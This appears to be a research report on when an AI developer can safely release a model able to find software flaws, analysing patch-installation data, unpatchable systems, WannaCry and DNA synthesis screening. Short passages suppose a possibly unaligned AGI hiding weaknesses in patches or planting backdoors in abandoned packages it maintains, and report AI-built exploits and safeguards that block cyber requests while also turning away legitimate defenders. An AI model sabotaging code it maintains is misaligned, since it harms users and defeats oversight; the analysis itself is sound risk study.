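In May, Anthropic said it had not released a model of this class because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It said it would make such models generally available once it had developed those safeguards. Release did not depend on maintainers patching, or users installing, any particular share of the fixes. Anthropic also promised to publish more detail about what the model had found once patches were "widely deployed", but gave no percentage. For individual open-source flaws, the dashboard reveals a finding when its disclosure window closes, whether or not the patch is widely deployed.

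On June 2, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations to the project, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It also said that the company had not yet developed the safeguards for a general release, and that they would have to be both strong and precise because cybersecurity work can be helpful or destructive. A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

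Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic passes questions about cybersecurity or biology from Fable 5 to a different model, Opus 4.8. This favors strong safeguards over precise ones, so it also turns away defenders with legitimate questions. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* identifies as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

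Nine weeks had passed since the launch of Glasswing, less time than a maintainer was then given to fix a single flaw. The latest pipeline figures, from May 22, showed 75 patches for 530 serious flaws. The release did not give the public the model's full offensive abilities, so the defenders' head start did not end that day. But users' protection from misuse of Fable 5 came almost entirely from the blocks rather than from patches.

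Since October, Anthropic has run a single program with three levels of access for vetted defenders. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For a user without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the access level meant for authorized simulated attacks, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The publicly available model therefore has this ability, and the safeguards block its use. The result is encouraging for ordinary requests, though a determined attacker would try to disguise the request.

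Basing a release on safeguards makes sense partly because a developer can build and test them itself, but can't make thousands of maintainers and users patch their software. If Anthropic had waited for nearly complete patching, it might never have released the model, and it believes hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will need such tools for defense. Waiting would also have helped for only a limited time, since in June the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

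That last expectation also counts against relying on safeguards alone. Anthropic's blocks don't stop an attacker who uses another company's model to find the same flaws. Once such a model is available, people are protected only if they have installed the patches or have another defense. A more cautious developer could require both strong safeguards and a stated level of coverage, and accept a longer delay. It would also need data on installation, which the Glasswing dashboard does not provide.

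## How fast published patches are installed

Companies that scan their customers' computers for known flaws collect data on patch installation. Most of the recent figures cover organizations, where several people usually have to act before a published patch protects a machine.

### From release to installation in an organization

Patching begins with a scanner, which checks the software on each computer against a catalog of known flaws and flags the machines that need the patch. It misses any machine that isn't connected to it, and the person responsible for a flagged machine may not read the results that day.

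Security staff then rank the patch against the others waiting to be installed. They also test it, since a patch can break programs that rely on the code it changes. Dumitraș (2015) describes a conflict between security and reliability, because installing a patch early gives attackers less time to use the flaw but makes it more likely that something will stop working. For an important server, staff may have to wait for a change window, an agreed period when they can interrupt the service. They often install the patch on a few machines before the rest, then scan again to confirm that the flaw is gone.

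Confirmation matters because one computer can hold several copies of the same faulty code. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), give the example of someone who updates the Flash video player but still has an old copy of it inside Adobe Reader. They found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and up to 118.

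### Automatic updates

Automatic updates spare the user most of these steps. Firefox, for example, downloads patches in the background and needs only a restart. Phones update in much the same way for as long as their makers support them. Organizations can use Autopatch, a similar service for Windows. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) reports that Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. This schedule doesn't show how many devices are protected, since a laptop that stays switched off will miss it.

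Nappa and colleagues used records from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows computers to measure how quickly patches were installed for 1,593 flaws in ten programs, including four browsers. For the typical flaw, half of the vulnerable computers had the patch after 45 days. Patches spread significantly faster in programs with automatic updates. The flaws date from 2008 to 2012, and Firefox updated itself automatically only from August 2012, so patches for a modern browser probably reach half of the vulnerable computers in less than 45 days.

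Fast installation is less helpful if the patch is unsafe. A staged rollout gives the maker a few days to notice crashes, but a possibly unaligned AGI could hide a weakness in the patch that causes no crashes. An automatic update service would then spread the weakness as quickly as it spreads good patches.

### Verizon's data on organizations

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report gives patching figures from more than 13,000 organizations for flaws in the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knows attackers have used. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026), organizations fully fixed 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The median organization had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from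 11.

The median of 43 days presumably covers only the flaws that organizations finished fixing. Verizon could not have calculated a median that included the other 74 percent, because more than half of the flaws would have had no completion date. The typical KEV flaw therefore stayed open on at least one machine for much longer than 43 days.

Verizon's announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), notes that the data predate the latest frontier AI models. The thousands of flaws that Anthropic has reported since April 2026 therefore did not contribute to the decline. Even so, for the first time in the report's 19 years, more breaches began with an exploited flaw (31 percent) than with stolen credentials.

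### Why 26 percent fixed and 9 percent open can both be true

Qualys, which sells products for finding and fixing flaws, supplied Verizon with more detailed records. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) analyzes 527 million instances of KEV flaws from the year to October 2025, compared with 296 million the year before, where an instance is one flaw on one machine. Of these, 35 percent were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent a year earlier. After 364 days, 9 percent were still open.

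Qualys's numbers look much better than Verizon's because the two companies count different units. Verizon counts flaws within organizations, and a flaw is fully fixed only when the organization has patched every affected machine. Qualys counts the machines. If a company patches 91 of its 100 affected computers, 9 percent of the instances are still open by Qualys's count, but by Verizon's the company has not fully fixed the flaw.

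Suppose each flaw affects 14 machines in an organization, and each machine independently has a 91 percent chance of getting the patch. The organization would patch all 14 machines for only 27 percent of its flaws. Real machines aren't independent, since one administrator often looks after many of them, but the calculation shows that an organization can patch most of its affected machines and still fully patch only a minority of its flaws.

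Which figure matters more depends on the attack. A thief targeting a particular company may need only one vulnerable machine, so Verizon's measure better reflects the risk. The share of vulnerable machines matters more for a worm that spreads between computers. A developer who requires a certain percentage of coverage before starting an offense-revealing task would have to specify what that is a percentage of.

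Tenable, a Qualys competitor that also contributed data to Verizon, grouped KEV flaws by type of product in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). In nearly every group, more than half of the affected machines were unpatched on average, far above 9 percent. Development tools had the highest share. Part of the difference may be that an average across flaws or products gives a rare program as much weight as a common one.

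### What the Qualys curve counts as day 0

Qualys measures time from the day CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalog, not necessarily the day the patch comes out. Organizations had fixed 12 percent of the 2025 instances before the listing, and Qualys records these as closed on day 0. After also subtracting the instances fixed on the day of the listing, 86 percent were still open at the start of the Qualys curve. CISA may list a flaw weeks or months after attackers first use it, so the time from patch to installation can be longer than the curve suggests.

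The data probably also make patching look faster than it usually is. A KEV listing is an official warning that attackers are using the flaw, and Qualys's customers pay to learn what they need to patch. An AGI doing defensive work would mostly write patches for flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Those patches would come without such a warning, so many system owners would give them a lower priority.

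### Fitting the coverage model

The coverage model introduced earlier needs a floor f and a half-life h. Taking 9 percent as the floor and 35 percent open at day 28 gives

0.35 = 0.09 + 0.91 × 2^(−28/h)

so h is about 15.5 days. The model then predicts that the uncovered share will reach 10 percent at about day 101 and will never reach 5 percent. The table compares this prediction with the measurements, and with a second version that starts at 86 percent and has two half-lives.

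| Instances still open | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 28 | Day 91 | Day 182 | Day 364 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qualys, year to October 2024** | 80% | 60% | 27% | 15% | 9% | 5% |
| **Qualys, year to October 2025** | 86% | 68% | 35% | 21% | 13% | 9% |
| **Model, h = 15.5 days** | 100% | 76% | 35% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| **Model, h = 18 days, then 60 days after day 28** | 86% | 68% | 35% | 22% | 13% | 10% |

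After the first month, the simple model greatly underestimates the share of instances that remain open. It predicts 11 percent at day 91, about half the share that Qualys found. The measured share did not fall to 10 percent until sometime between day 182 and day 280, at least 81 days later than predicted. Starting the model from 86 percent corrects the first week, but it fits the later months only if the half-life becomes about three times as long. The second version fits well because its half-lives come from the same data, so it describes one year and may not predict the next.

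Patching probably slows down because some machines take longer to patch than others. Staff can patch an ordinary office computer quickly, while a server that needs tests and a scheduled maintenance period stays unpatched for longer. Patch times for individual flaws also vary widely. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a toolkit for building Java programs, the average time to a fix was 266 days, more than five times the median. For a flaw in Cisco IOS XE, which runs network equipment, even the median was 232 days.

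The middle of the curve is somewhat uncertain. Qualys's main analysis, which groups records by calendar year, finds 12 percent of instances open at day 90, while the table shows 21 percent at day 91. The company says figures from the two groupings may differ "slightly", but this gap is larger than that. A single half-life would fit the 12 percent figure fairly well. A cautious developer would plan for the slower curve, with 21 percent still open.

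The 9 percent floor is also approximate. The open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364, so patching had nearly stopped. But flaws that CISA listed late in the year were observed for less time, which may make the share still open near day 364 look smaller than it was. On the other hand, some very old instances eventually close. In the first year of Qualys's data, 18 percent were open after 364 days, but only 11 percent were still open when the company stopped counting.

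Owners sometimes retire vulnerable systems instead of patching them. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which used the search engine Shodan to examine exposed systems, found some sharper drops in the number of vulnerable machines. Each drop happened because owners retired systems that had reached the end of their life.

### Does a larger number of patches slow installation?

In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), Saeed Abbasi, who heads threat research at Qualys, argues that results worsened in 2025 because defenders, working as fast as before, had 78 percent more instances to handle. The median time from detection to fix stayed at nine days.

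That median is weak evidence because it covers only the instances that organizations had closed, and many slow repairs of recent flaws had not yet happened when Qualys counted. Volume also can't be the whole explanation, since the number of instances more than doubled the year before, from 121 million to 296 million, while the share still open at day 28 fell from 35 to 27 percent. Organizations may have been able to handle that increase but not the next one. Qualys also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells the automated patching it recommends.

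Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, agrees that organizations can't simply patch faster. "We have reached the speed of light," he said in a presentation covered in IT Brew's *By the numbers* (2026). In each of the four years of Qualys's data, organizations fixed between 37 and 42 percent of instances in the first week after detection. But Autopatch is designed to offer a patch to 90 percent of devices in the same time, so the limit can't be technical for every kind of machine. It seems to come from the approvals, tests and change windows that organizations choose to require, often for good reasons.

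If volume does slow installation, defensive research by an AGI would slow it further. An AGI that found ten thousand flaws would give owners ten thousand more patches to install when they already can't keep up. A half-life from 2025 would then be too short to use for planning, and the floor could also be higher.

### How much time attackers need

Nappa and colleagues compared the spread of patches with the dates on which exploits, or working means of attacking a flaw, appeared. When an exploit came out, the median share of vulnerable computers with the patch was at most 14 percent, even though the programs were common and their makers usually began patching within a week of disclosure.

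Attackers have become much faster since then. Google's figure for the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*) to five days by 2023 (Information Security Buzz). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's security company Mandiant, estimates a mean of minus seven days for 2025, which means that exploitation came a week before the patch on average.

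A few very early attacks can shift this mean a great deal, so it doesn't show that attackers typically have a head start of one week. The mean covers both flaws that attackers used before a patch existed, known as zero-days, and flaws that they used only afterward. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025. Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers used 182 days before its disclosure. If attackers first used 25 other flaws on the day of the patch, the mean for all 26 would be minus seven days.

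The average also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use. Qualys estimates that less than 1 percent of disclosed flaws have a confirmed exploit that works remotely. A typical flaw therefore puts an unpatched machine in less danger than the Mandiant figure suggests, at least as long as building an exploit takes scarce expert labor.

Faster patching can't prevent the first attacks on a zero-day. But if an AGI finds a flaw that no attacker knows about, and its developer keeps the finding private, the danger starts to grow when a patch is released. The relevant figure in that case is the time from patch to exploit.

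### What attackers learn from a patch

Project Zero dropped its 30-day allowance partly because attackers can use a patch to find which code changed. Even if the maker keeps its description of the flaw secret, anyone with both the old and new versions of the program can compare them.

Owners used to have some time to install a patch before attackers could exploit the flaw it fixed, because turning a patch into an exploit was slow work done by a small number of specialists. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recall that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. Of 25 flaws that Mandiant analyzed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

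Their own experiments suggest that AI can cut the time needed to turn a patch into a working exploit from weeks to hours. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. It also exploited eight of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for about $2,000 each on average. Claude Opus 4.8, which was already public, exploited two of the Firefox flaws and none of the Windows ones.

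These results don't translate directly into attacks on real users. The Firefox tests ran on one component of the browser, outside the full program, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards on its public models. A criminal would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But building the exploit was the step that most often held attackers back, and in the experiment it required no human specialist.

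The second version of the model above assumes that a patch spreads after its release at the rate Qualys measured after a KEV listing. An attacker who needs 59 days to build an exploit then finds 27 percent of machines unpatched. That share rises to 54 percent if the exploit takes 14 days and 83 percent if it takes one day. To get the share down to 35 percent within one day, owners would have to cut the initial half-life from 18 days to about 15 hours.

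In open-source software, attackers can sometimes start before users have any patch to install. Mozilla adds Firefox fixes to its public source code before it ships them to users, and the median gap was 19 days for the patches in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic tested fixes that had already been public for at least 90 days, but an attacker who started when the fix appeared and worked as fast as in the experiment would have had the first exploit about 18 days before users could get the corrected browser. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

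A developer with an AGI could reduce this exposure by coordinating releases so that makers publish a fix's source code and the finished update together. It could also favor defenses that don't depend on repairing one flaw at a time. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. Pinto recommends dividing networks into separate parts, so that an attacker who gets into one machine can't easily reach the others. These changes take more work than a patch, and they are least likely to reach the industrial controllers and medical devices whose owners already struggle to install ordinary updates.

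## Systems that will never be patched

Almost a year after an official warning, 9 percent of the flaws on Qualys customers' machines were still open. Some owners were just slow, but others had no patch or no safe way to install one. Machines with no usable patch are part of the floor of the coverage model.

### Products past end of support

Software reaches end of support when its maker stops releasing fixes for it. The largest recent case is Windows 10, for which Microsoft ended regular support on October 14, 2025. At the end of that month, 41.7 percent of Windows computers still ran it, according to figures from the analytics company StatCounter cited in Novyny.live's *Windows 10 is falling behind*. Another 2.5 percent ran Windows 7, and 0.2 percent ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting more than eleven years earlier.

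Later counts differ a good deal. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction, nears 75% market share* gives StatCounter's figure for February 2026. Windows Latest's *windows 10s extended support ends in eight month* (2026) reports the security company ESET's estimate for German households. Hale's *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (2026) gives a lower figure. It comes from Lansweeper, which tracks equipment for organizations, according to TechSpot's *One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10* (2026).

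| Date | Computers counted | Share on Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **End of October 2025** | Windows computers worldwide (StatCounter) | 42% |
| **January 2026** | PCs in German households (ESET) | 48% |
| **February 2026** | Windows computers worldwide (StatCounter) | 26% |
| **July 2026** | Windows PCs in organizations (Lansweeper) | 17% |

The drop in StatCounter's estimate of Windows 10's share, from 42 to 26 percent in four months, is probably partly noise. The company estimates shares from website visits, and *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) reports that StatCounter's figure for Windows 11 was 71.5 percent in September 2026, slightly lower than in February. Still, WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) reports a record low for Windows 10 that September, with the largest change in Germany. Website counts also miss machines that nobody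 uses for browsing, such as a hospital scanner or a factory controller.

These percentages count patched and unpatched computers together. Microsoft still makes security updates for Windows 10, but owners have to enroll to get them, so a PC whose owner has never heard of the program gets none. Updates for home computers were due to end in October 2026, but *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027* (Sims, 2026) reports that Microsoft added a year without a formal announcement. Enrollment is free for home users in the European Economic Area. Elsewhere, they can pay $30, redeem 1,000 Microsoft reward points, or back up the PC's settings to a Microsoft account. Businesses pay a price that rises each year.

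Many owners of Windows 10 PCs can't simply move to Windows 11, which requires a security chip called TPM 2.0, a protected startup process and a fairly recent processor (Jacobs, *Windows 11 hits 72% share as Windows 10 fades*). According to Sims, hundreds of millions of Windows 10 machines don't meet these requirements. Buying a new PC is one of the surest remedies for old software, but new PCs have become more expensive because AI companies are buying so much of the world's memory for data centers.

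### Abandoned packages

Commercial programs consist mostly of open-source code written by others. *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (2026) cites estimates of 80 to 90 percent. Each open-source package can depend on others, so thousands of projects may rely on one whose author has stopped working on it. A researcher who finds a flaw in that package may have nobody to report it to.

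Version lag, a common measure of whether a package is out of date, can miss abandonment. It measures how far the copy in use has fallen behind the newest release. An abandoned package has no new releases, so its version lag is zero and it looks up to date. *MALTA* (2026) tested this on 11,047 packages in Debian, a version of Linux, by also considering activity in each project's repository. Of the packages that looked low-risk by version lag alone, 62.2 percent became high-risk. These packages had gone an average of 2,019 days (about five and a half years) since their last code change, and the owners of 9.8 percent had formally archived the repository.

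The 62.2 percent is a share of the packages that had looked safe, not of all packages, and a high-risk package doesn't necessarily contain a serious flaw. A small program that does one job may need no changes for years, and Debian's own volunteers can repair a package after its author has left. The figure is better read as a warning that much of this software probably has no upstream developer who will respond when someone finds a flaw.

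### Devices that contain old code

Makers of routers, cameras, firewalls and industrial controllers copy open-source libraries into their products, and repairing a library doesn't repair the copies. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, illustrate this with Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers steal sensitive information from servers in 2014. The fix was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But for a device with a built-in web page, the manufacturer had to obtain the repaired web server, rebuild the device's software, test it and send out an update, which took weeks. Devices whose manufacturers had gone out of business never received the update.

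Industrial and medical equipment is also hard to update. A plant that runs day and night may be able to install an update only during a planned shutdown. The supplier of a medical device may have to test the changed software, and sometimes seek new approval, before a hospital can use it. The equipment also tends to stay in use after its software is no longer supported, because replacing a scanner that still takes good pictures is expensive.

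The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that about 5 percent of the computers and medical equipment in Britain's National Health Service were still running Windows XP in May 2017, three years after regular support had ended. Some MRI scanners had XP built in. Hospitals could not update these scanners themselves, and the suppliers that managed them often gave poor support. Industrial equipment is harder to count, partly because an ordinary security scan can disturb a controller, so owners may avoid scanning it.

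### Firms that were not worth attacking

In other cases a patch exists and would work on the machine, but the owner does not install it. Murphy and Stone call such owners "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper contrasts them with companies like Google, which can quickly turn new research into better defenses.

Their main evidence is a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The newer *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* puts the figure at 34 percent of 2,112 businesses and 20 percent of charities, and does not list it among the measures that improved. A policy is only a rough guide to practice, since a shop with two laptops that update themselves may be well protected without one, and a large firm may ignore the one it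 has. But the survey also found that a computing specialist looked after security in just 3 percent of the smallest businesses, and that 46 percent of the businesses that had seen government guidance did nothing about it.

A large firm can be in the same position, as Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, was in 2017. In March the maintainers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax's staff finished patching within days, except for one forgotten application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in through it on May 13 and took records on about 148 million people before the company shut the application down on July 30. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of equipment, but Equifax had carried out neither.

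Neglected systems like these have often escaped attack, and Murphy and Stone give an economic explanation. A criminal attacks when the expected gain is larger than the cost. Until recently, nearly every attack needed skilled people, who were scarce, risked arrest, and could often earn a good living legally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a small firm has a one in ten chance of bringing in $5,000, so the expected gain is $500. If the work for each attempt costs $3,000, a criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI does the work for $50, the firm becomes worth attacking, even though its computers haven't changed. In the coverage model, the uncovered share stays the same and the harm from each uncovered machine goes up.

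One objection is that criminals spare most targets because too much damage would provoke governments into hunting them down. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as more people are able to attack, and that attackers can't predict the damage anyway. The group behind the 2021 attack on the Colonial pipeline, for example, said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages. Murphy and Stone also accept that AI will help defenders, and expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders if they invest enough, which trailing-edge organizations by definition don't. All of this is a forecast, and they infer the shortage of attackers from the number of easy targets that nobody attacked. The inference seems reasonable, and in experiments since then, exploits have become much cheaper to build.

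### WannaCry

Worms had these economics before AI, because infecting one more victim costs the author nothing. The WannaCry worm locked the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom.

An organization that holds back offensive knowledge can lose control of it. The US National Security Agency had kept a flaw in Windows secret for years when hackers obtained its method for exploiting the flaw. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017, and a working exploit was public about a month later. On May 12, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Murphy and Stone put the losses above $4 billion, although the attackers collected only about $250,000.

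In England, the worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of the NHS's 236 trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals and other services. Another 46 trusts were not infected but reported disruption, many because they had shut down their own systems or shared data with a trust that had. The worm also infected 595 doctors' practices. NHS England identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated that the total was about 19,000.

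Most of the NHS devices that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and the March patch would have protected them. More than 90 percent of NHS devices used Windows 7. Windows XP, which people often associate with the attack, had no patch when the worm arrived, but XP machines were a minority of the cases. The NHS infections were mainly a failure to install an available patch, and only partly a case of systems that nobody could patch.

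NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems, had also warned trusts twice, asking them on March 17 and April 28 to install the patch. It had no formal way to check whether they had done so and no power to make them. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The National Audit Office found no clear link between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership. Infected trusts tended to be large, though, and some trusts blamed the difficulty of joining up computer systems after mergers.

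Patching went faster once the danger was obvious. Suppliers worked through the weekend, and by the evening of Sunday, May 14, 44 percent of doctors' practices had the necessary patches. By then a security researcher had stopped the worm from locking more devices, by triggering a kill switch in its code on the first evening. More than half of the practices would still have been vulnerable to a second attack that had no such switch.

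### Protection without a patch

An owner can disconnect a vulnerable machine from the network. The National Audit Office concluded that isolation could have protected hospital equipment running XP. But isolation also makes equipment less useful. During the attack, some hospitals could not send MRI results to clinicians elsewhere in the building, and staff went back to pen and paper. Isolated machines can still be infected by a memory stick or a technician's laptop, and someone may reconnect them because the workaround is too slow.

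Filtering keeps the machine connected but blocks dangerous traffic. According to the National Audit Office, trusts that managed their internet-facing firewalls properly would have escaped infection whether or not they had patched. This makes filtering the best remedy for many old systems, and a machine behind a good filter counts as covered against that attack. But a filter at the edge of a network doesn't stop an infection that is already inside, and it can miss a new variant of the attack. A filter written for one flaw also has to describe the traffic it blocks, which gives attackers a clue about the flaw.

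A maker can issue an emergency patch for a product it no longer supports, as Microsoft did for XP immediately after WannaCry. That patch came too late for anyone already infected, and it had to reach machines whose owners had stopped expecting updates. Hospitals couldn't install it on scanners that only the supplier could change. Outside companies also patch unsupported products. One of them, 0patch, has promised patches for Windows 10 until 2030, but its customers have to find it, trust it and keep subscribing. In both cases, someone has to decide to repair each new flaw.

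Replacement removes the old system altogether, but it is slow. The British government told the NHS in 2014 that it was essential to have plans for leaving XP, and three years later the move was still incomplete. Owners of old PCs can sometimes keep the hardware and replace only the software, as France plans to do by moving 2.5 million government workstations from Windows to Linux. A small firm that runs its own server may find it most practical to move to an online service whose provider installs the patches. The exposure continues until the changeover is finished, and for longer wherever someone keeps an old machine "just in case".

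The European Union has tried to keep new products from losing support so soon. Its Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 11, 2027, requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities in products with digital elements throughout a stated support period. The period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Where practical, products must install security updates automatically by default, so owners don't have to install them themselves, which many fail to do.

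The law leaves much of the present floor untouched. Products sold before that date are mostly exempt from its design and support rules unless someone substantially modifies them, and medical devices and cars come under separate legislation. A controller that runs for twenty years could outlast its support period by a decade or more, and a manufacturer that has closed can't supply updates. The act should therefore lower the floor gradually, as people replace old products with new ones. A developer deciding when to start an offense-revealing task in the next few years can expect little help from it.

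### Could AI maintain the old code?

If AI can write patches cheaply, it might maintain software that people have abandoned. In 2025 Murphy and Stone thought this would help only a little at first, partly because AI systems were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. That reason is out of date, at least for small repairs, since Canonical now uses AI to adapt fixes to older versions of Linux. Their other reason, that faster fixes do not help organizations that never install them, holds up better.

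| Step | What AI could do | Who must still act |
|---|---|---|
| **Find the old system** | Search network traffic and match software to known flaws | The owner, to allow the search and say what the machine is for |
| **Repair or rewrite the code** | Most of the work, if it has the source code | The maker, to supply the code if it is not public |
| **Test the result** | Write tests and run them in a simulation | Someone with a real device, and sometimes a regulator |
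| **Release the update** | Prepare the files | The maker, if the device accepts only updates with its digital signature |
| **Install it** | Plan the work and restore the old version if it fails | The owner, to accept the interruption and the risk |

Abandoned open-source packages have a fairly good chance of being patched. Anyone can read and legally change the source code, and a Linux distributor can ship the repaired version to users who already receive its updates. With AI labor, many of these packages could be patched late instead of never. An AI tool could also have found the application that Equifax's staff forgot. But Murphy and Stone caution that every company's network is different, so fitting such a tool to each one costs money, which trailing-edge organizations are reluctant to spend.

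A hospital scanner is close to the opposite case. The supplier holds the source code, and the hospital can't install anything without its help. An AGI might work out a repair from the installed program alone, but a hospital would be unwise to put patients in a scanner with unapproved software. If the supplier has closed, there may be nobody left who can sign an update.

Rewriting old programs also introduces new errors, because code that has run for twenty years often handles odd cases that nobody wrote down. A plant manager has good reason to keep a controller with a known flaw behind a filter rather than install a new version that might stop the production line.

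Maintaining old code would also give a possibly unaligned AGI lasting influence. In 2024 users of XZ Utils, a common compression tool, learned that a contributor had hidden a backdoor in it after spending about two years earning the trust of its overworked maintainer. An AGI that took over ten thousand abandoned packages would have that kind of access to all of them, and few people would be checking its changes.

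## Gaps in DNA synthesis screening: suppliers and benchtop machines

A company that sells synthetic DNA can endanger people who have never dealt with it, whereas an organization that neglects its software mostly endangers itself and the people whose data it holds. Laboratories order custom DNA for research on subjects such as vaccines and crops, but a few of the sequences they could order come from dangerous pathogens. Synthesis screening means checking orders and customers for danger before making the DNA. Its coverage is the share of suppliers, or of DNA-making machines, that carry out these checks.

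Screening matters for defense-first ordering because a dangerous biological design does no harm until someone turns it into physical material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and biological capability. If nearly every supplier screened well, a developer could accept somewhat more risk from an AGI's biological answers, but no developer can rely on such widespread screening today.

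### How a supplier checks an order

A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier its sequence as a string of letters. Software compares the sequence with databases of sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, and the supplier decides whether to fill the order. Jason Gammack describes this process from a DNA supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

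Vaccine developers need DNA from dangerous viruses, so the supplier can't refuse every order that matches. Screening therefore depends heavily on how well an employee can judge whether a customer's explanation is true.

That judgment takes time, and much of that time goes to false alarms. RTX BBN advertises a false-positive rate below 2 percent for its screening tool, according to a list of tools from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. At a rate of 2 percent, a supplier that receives 5,000 harmless orders a week would have to review 100 of them, and some customers would wait days for their DNA.

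Gammack says that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, and that a competitor that doesn't screen may win the order. According to a one-page brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), many American suppliers screen voluntarily, but some in the United States and many abroad skip it to save money.

A supplier that screens orders pays the cost, while nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. This is less of a problem with software patches, because an owner who installs one gets a safer machine. Everett Rogers listed an advantage for the adopter among the qualities that speed adoption, and screening offers suppliers very little beyond a good reputation. Cheaper tools reduce only part of the cost. SecureDNA, a nonprofit, gives suppliers free screening software that uses cryptography to keep customers' sequences confidential,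 but suppliers still need staff to follow up on matches.

### How many suppliers screen

Voluntary screening took years to organize. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the subject drew much more attention in 2006, after a reporter for *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London apartment. In 2009 five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and wrote a common screening protocol.

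According to Battelle's *How Do We Know a Sequence Screening Program Is Effective?*, consortium members that make DNA must pass an initial screening test and agree to follow the protocol. Gammack, whose company follows the consortium's approach, calls it useful but "largely an honor system".

The IGSC has long estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Sarah Carter went further in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a 2023 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), writing that nearly all synthetic DNA came from central suppliers that screened. Both statements are about market share, and a few large companies can dominate a market with hundreds of sellers.

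The share of suppliers is probably much lower. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which promotes screening and offers a free tool called the Common Mechanism, has mapped more than 700 companies in 81 countries. According to a copy of its page on Longterm Wiki, the total includes resellers and makers of DNA synthesis machines, and more than 500 of the companies need to screen orders to be sure of complying with local policy. That figure does not show how many of them do screen.

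The IGSC has a few dozen members, and even 50 would be only 7 percent of the companies on the map. Some suppliers outside the consortium also screen, so the share of companies that screen is higher, but there seems to be no reliable public count. The funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) treats this goal as not yet met.

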